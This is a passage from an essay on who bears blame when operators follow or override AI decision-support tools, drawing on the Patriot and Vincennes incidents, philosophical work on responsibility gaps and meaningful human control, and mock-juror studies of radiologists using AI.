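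This is a good defence for people who had to use a bad tool, but it has limits. An officer who can't tell why an opaque tool disagrees still knows that it disagrees, and can ask for another drone pass. A tool's frequent errors are a reason to give its warnings less weight, but they don't make the analyst's judgment any better. A superior who orders staff to use the software hasn't ordered them to fire. The defence is strongest when the tool's design or the pace of events prevents any further check, as nearly happened on the Vincennes.

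The same excuse can arise when crews follow a wrong output, as they did in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery destroyed a British Tornado, killing its two crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and if the classification had been right, waiting could have killed them. About a week later, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Breaking Defense, this happened after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control.

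A crew in that position could hardly have known how likely a missile classification was to be wrong, but the people who planned the campaign could have. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's count for the first 30 days of the war, in which Patriot units faced nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 friendly flights. If the software recognised all nine attacks and mistook only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would produce 41 false classifications, and more than four in five of its "missiles" would be friendly aircraft.

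*Machine Failing* reports that training exercises had already exposed the Patriot's trouble in telling friend from foe, and that the advisory board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. After the shootdowns, the Army's research laboratory began a project on the vigilance of Patriot crews. The researchers ended by warning against blaming the crews too much, and pointed to design decisions that were expensive to correct later. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades, also criticised the crews' training. He wrote that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew becomes, in effect, fully automated.

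The same test should apply to people who follow a tool and people who override it: whether they had good reason to trust or distrust this output, whether they used the checks they had time for, and how bad it would have been to wait. By that test, the crew that shot down the Tornado is less to blame than a commander who has ten unhurried minutes and never reads the contrary label on the screen.

### Whether anyone is left to blame

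Some philosophers worry that everyone involved could have an excuse, leaving nobody responsible. Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in a 2004 article on machines that learn. A manufacturer can answer for a machine whose behaviour it can predict, but neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control a machine that changes its own rules through experience. Under the usual conditions for responsibility, neither can then fairly be blamed for what the machine does.

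Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon kills people in a way that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow argues that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for such deaths, so using these weapons would be wrong.

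Decision support seems to avoid Sparrow's problem because a person chooses the target. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, notes a different concern, that teams of people and AI can spread decisions so widely that responsibility becomes obscure. In such cases, someone is often to blame but hard to identify. If a headquarters sets a pace that makes checking impossible, for example, a good record can identify who set it.

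Sometimes, though, civilians may die even when everyone has acted reasonably. In 2022 Peter Königs questioned whether having no one to blame would then be such a serious problem. People accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. This is difficult to apply to targeting because those who benefit from calling a death an accident often control the evidence.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argue that there are several responsibility gaps, and that closing one may leave others open. There may be nobody to blame, nobody able to explain the decision, no public body that can demand an explanation, or nobody who felt obliged to prevent the harm. After Flight 655, for example, the Pentagon published a detailed explanation but found nobody culpable. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the passengers' deaths without admitting legal liability.

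Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite error, blaming a person who had little control. In a 2019 article, she argues that the operator nearest to an accident can become a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

The Vincennes fits part of Elish's argument. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported, as the findings leaked, that blame had fallen on the sailors who misread the radar data. The Navy disciplined nobody, but the blame alone was enough to keep attention off the contractor. The Patriot investigations eventually turned from the operators to the system. Elish's idea is a useful warning that inquiries tend to stop at the operator, but it doesn't show that the operator is innocent, since an officer who refused to read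 a warning could also claim to be a crumple zone.

Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) offer a way to tell when a person's control is real. Their account of meaningful human control has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the whole system, including its people and procedures, responds to the reasons that ought to matter. If evidence appears that the vehicle is a civilian tanker, the attack should stop.
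- **Tracing:** at least one person in its design or use understands what the system can and cannot do, and recognises that they may be responsible for what it does.

On this account, approving every strike is not enough if the procedure hides every disagreement from the commander, because the system then fails to track an important reason. Tracing fails too if nobody who chose, installed or used the tool understood that it fails in snow. The conditions also count against a commander who ignores a sound warning, because the procedure produced a reason to stop and the commander prevented it from having any effect.

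Hepworth and colleagues think meaningful human control is a poor fit for war because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them closely, whereas commanders normally state an aim and limits and then trust subordinates to act. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, and note that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Their objection applies to versions of meaningful human control that demand constant supervision. It has less force against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version, which does not require anyone to operate the system directly. Human command would also still require commanders to understand the tool, because they can't set sensible limits for it otherwise.

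Tracing also draws in integrators, who fit a developer's software into an organisation's existing procedures and whom inquiries often miss. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) point out that people tend to blame a failure on either "design faults" or "user error", which leaves integrators out. They write about decisions to go to war, but targeting depends on the same integration work. In the Minab case, the missing link between the analyst's tool and the targeting database was a failure of integration, if officials described it correctly.

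CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and finds that organisations can use similar technology very differently, depending on training, doctrine and procedure. Senior people make those choices, so they share responsibility for a bad override if they never told staff when to trust the tool, and for staff following bad advice from it if they rewarded speed.

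### How outsiders judge a doctor who overrides AI

Researchers have not run a good test of how outsiders judge a commander who ignores a targeting tool. The closest evidence comes from studies in which mock jurors read about an injured patient and decide whether the doctor was at fault.

In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 American adults a case in which a patient sued a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but the AI's role varied. The table gives the percentage of participants who thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care.

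| | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56 | 65 |
| AI missed it too | 50 | 64 |
| AI found it | 73 | 79 |

A correct warning from the AI made participants considerably more likely to blame the radiologist, but the AI's agreement with the radiologist did not reduce blame by a statistically significant amount. Participants were more lenient when they also learned how often the AI was wrong, at least in the brain-bleed case. This is sensible because a doctor has a better reason to dismiss a warning from a tool that raises many false alarms.

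A later experiment tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects how jurors judge a missed finding. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent injury. Nearly 75 percent of mock jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's help, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had read it twice.

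The jurors were probably right to treat a second reading as a sign of care. But the patient suffered the same injury, and jurors could be as lenient after a hurried second look as after a thorough one. An armed force that required a second click to confirm a decision might protect its officers from blame without making anyone on the ground safer.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked a representative sample of 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received advice from an AI. Each person read one of four cases, in which the AI recommended either standard or non-standard treatment and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The doctor's decision harmed the patient in every case, according to HealthExec, a trade news site. When the AI recommended standard treatment, doctors who accepted the advice faced less blame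 than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard treatment, doctors got no similar protection from rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment.

So participants did not simply favour tradition. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by Medical Economics (2025), thinks jurors may come to see following AI as the reasonable choice, but says doctors are safest for now using it to confirm their own judgment. Alexander Stremitzer, who co-authored the study, says in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because that could prevent harm.

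These results apply only loosely to the military. The participants judged civil negligence after reading a short description, whereas a commander usually answers to superiors, military investigators or a court-martial. Every case ended in harm, so the experiments can't show how people judge an override that turns out well, or separate the effect of the doctor's reasons on their judgments from the effect of the outcome. Real court cases offer little guidance, even in medicine. In Stanford FSI's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, the legal scholar Michelle Mello describes the signals from AI cases so far as "pretty faint".

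The radiologists in these experiments also failed to act, while a commander who ignores a "tanker" label may kill someone by firing. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Outsiders might therefore judge the commander even more harshly than the radiologist. They might be more forgiving of a commander who ignored a correct "launcher" label and held fire, even if the launcher then killed as many people.

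### Whether blame teaches people to comply

If people expect more blame for wrongly overriding the tool than for wrongly agreeing with it, they have a reason to follow it against their own judgment. The brain-bleed figures allow a rough estimate of how strong that reason is. Suppose a radiologist who disagrees with an AI cares only about avoiding blame, and expects a 73 percent chance of blame after wrongly overriding the tool and 50 percent after wrongly following it. Let p be the chance that the tool is right. The risk of blame is then 0.73p for overriding and 0.50(1 − p) for following, so following is less risky whenever p is above about 41 percent.

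This radiologist would follow the tool even when they thought it was somewhat more likely to be wrong than right. If both kinds of mistake were blamed equally, the threshold would be 50 percent. The difference is modest, and the 50 percent figure comes from doctors who agreed with the AI rather than doctors who gave in to it. But the difference applies to close cases, where a second opinion is most useful, and an officer who fears for their career may respond more strongly than this.

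In targeting, following the tool isn't always the cautious choice. An analyst who fears blame for overriding the tool may let a recommended attack go ahead, although the same fear may save someone's life when the tool flags a possible civilian. An armed force that wants caution could let people hold fire against the tool's advice if they record a doubt, but require specific evidence and a second person's agreement before they attack against it.

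A force could be more lenient with people who override the tool for good reasons without excusing those who refuse to look at its output. It could protect analysts whose recorded reasons were sound at the time, much as pilots who report honest mistakes are protected. The force would have to honour that protection even when the vehicle turns out to have been a launcher and its rockets have killed the force's own soldiers.
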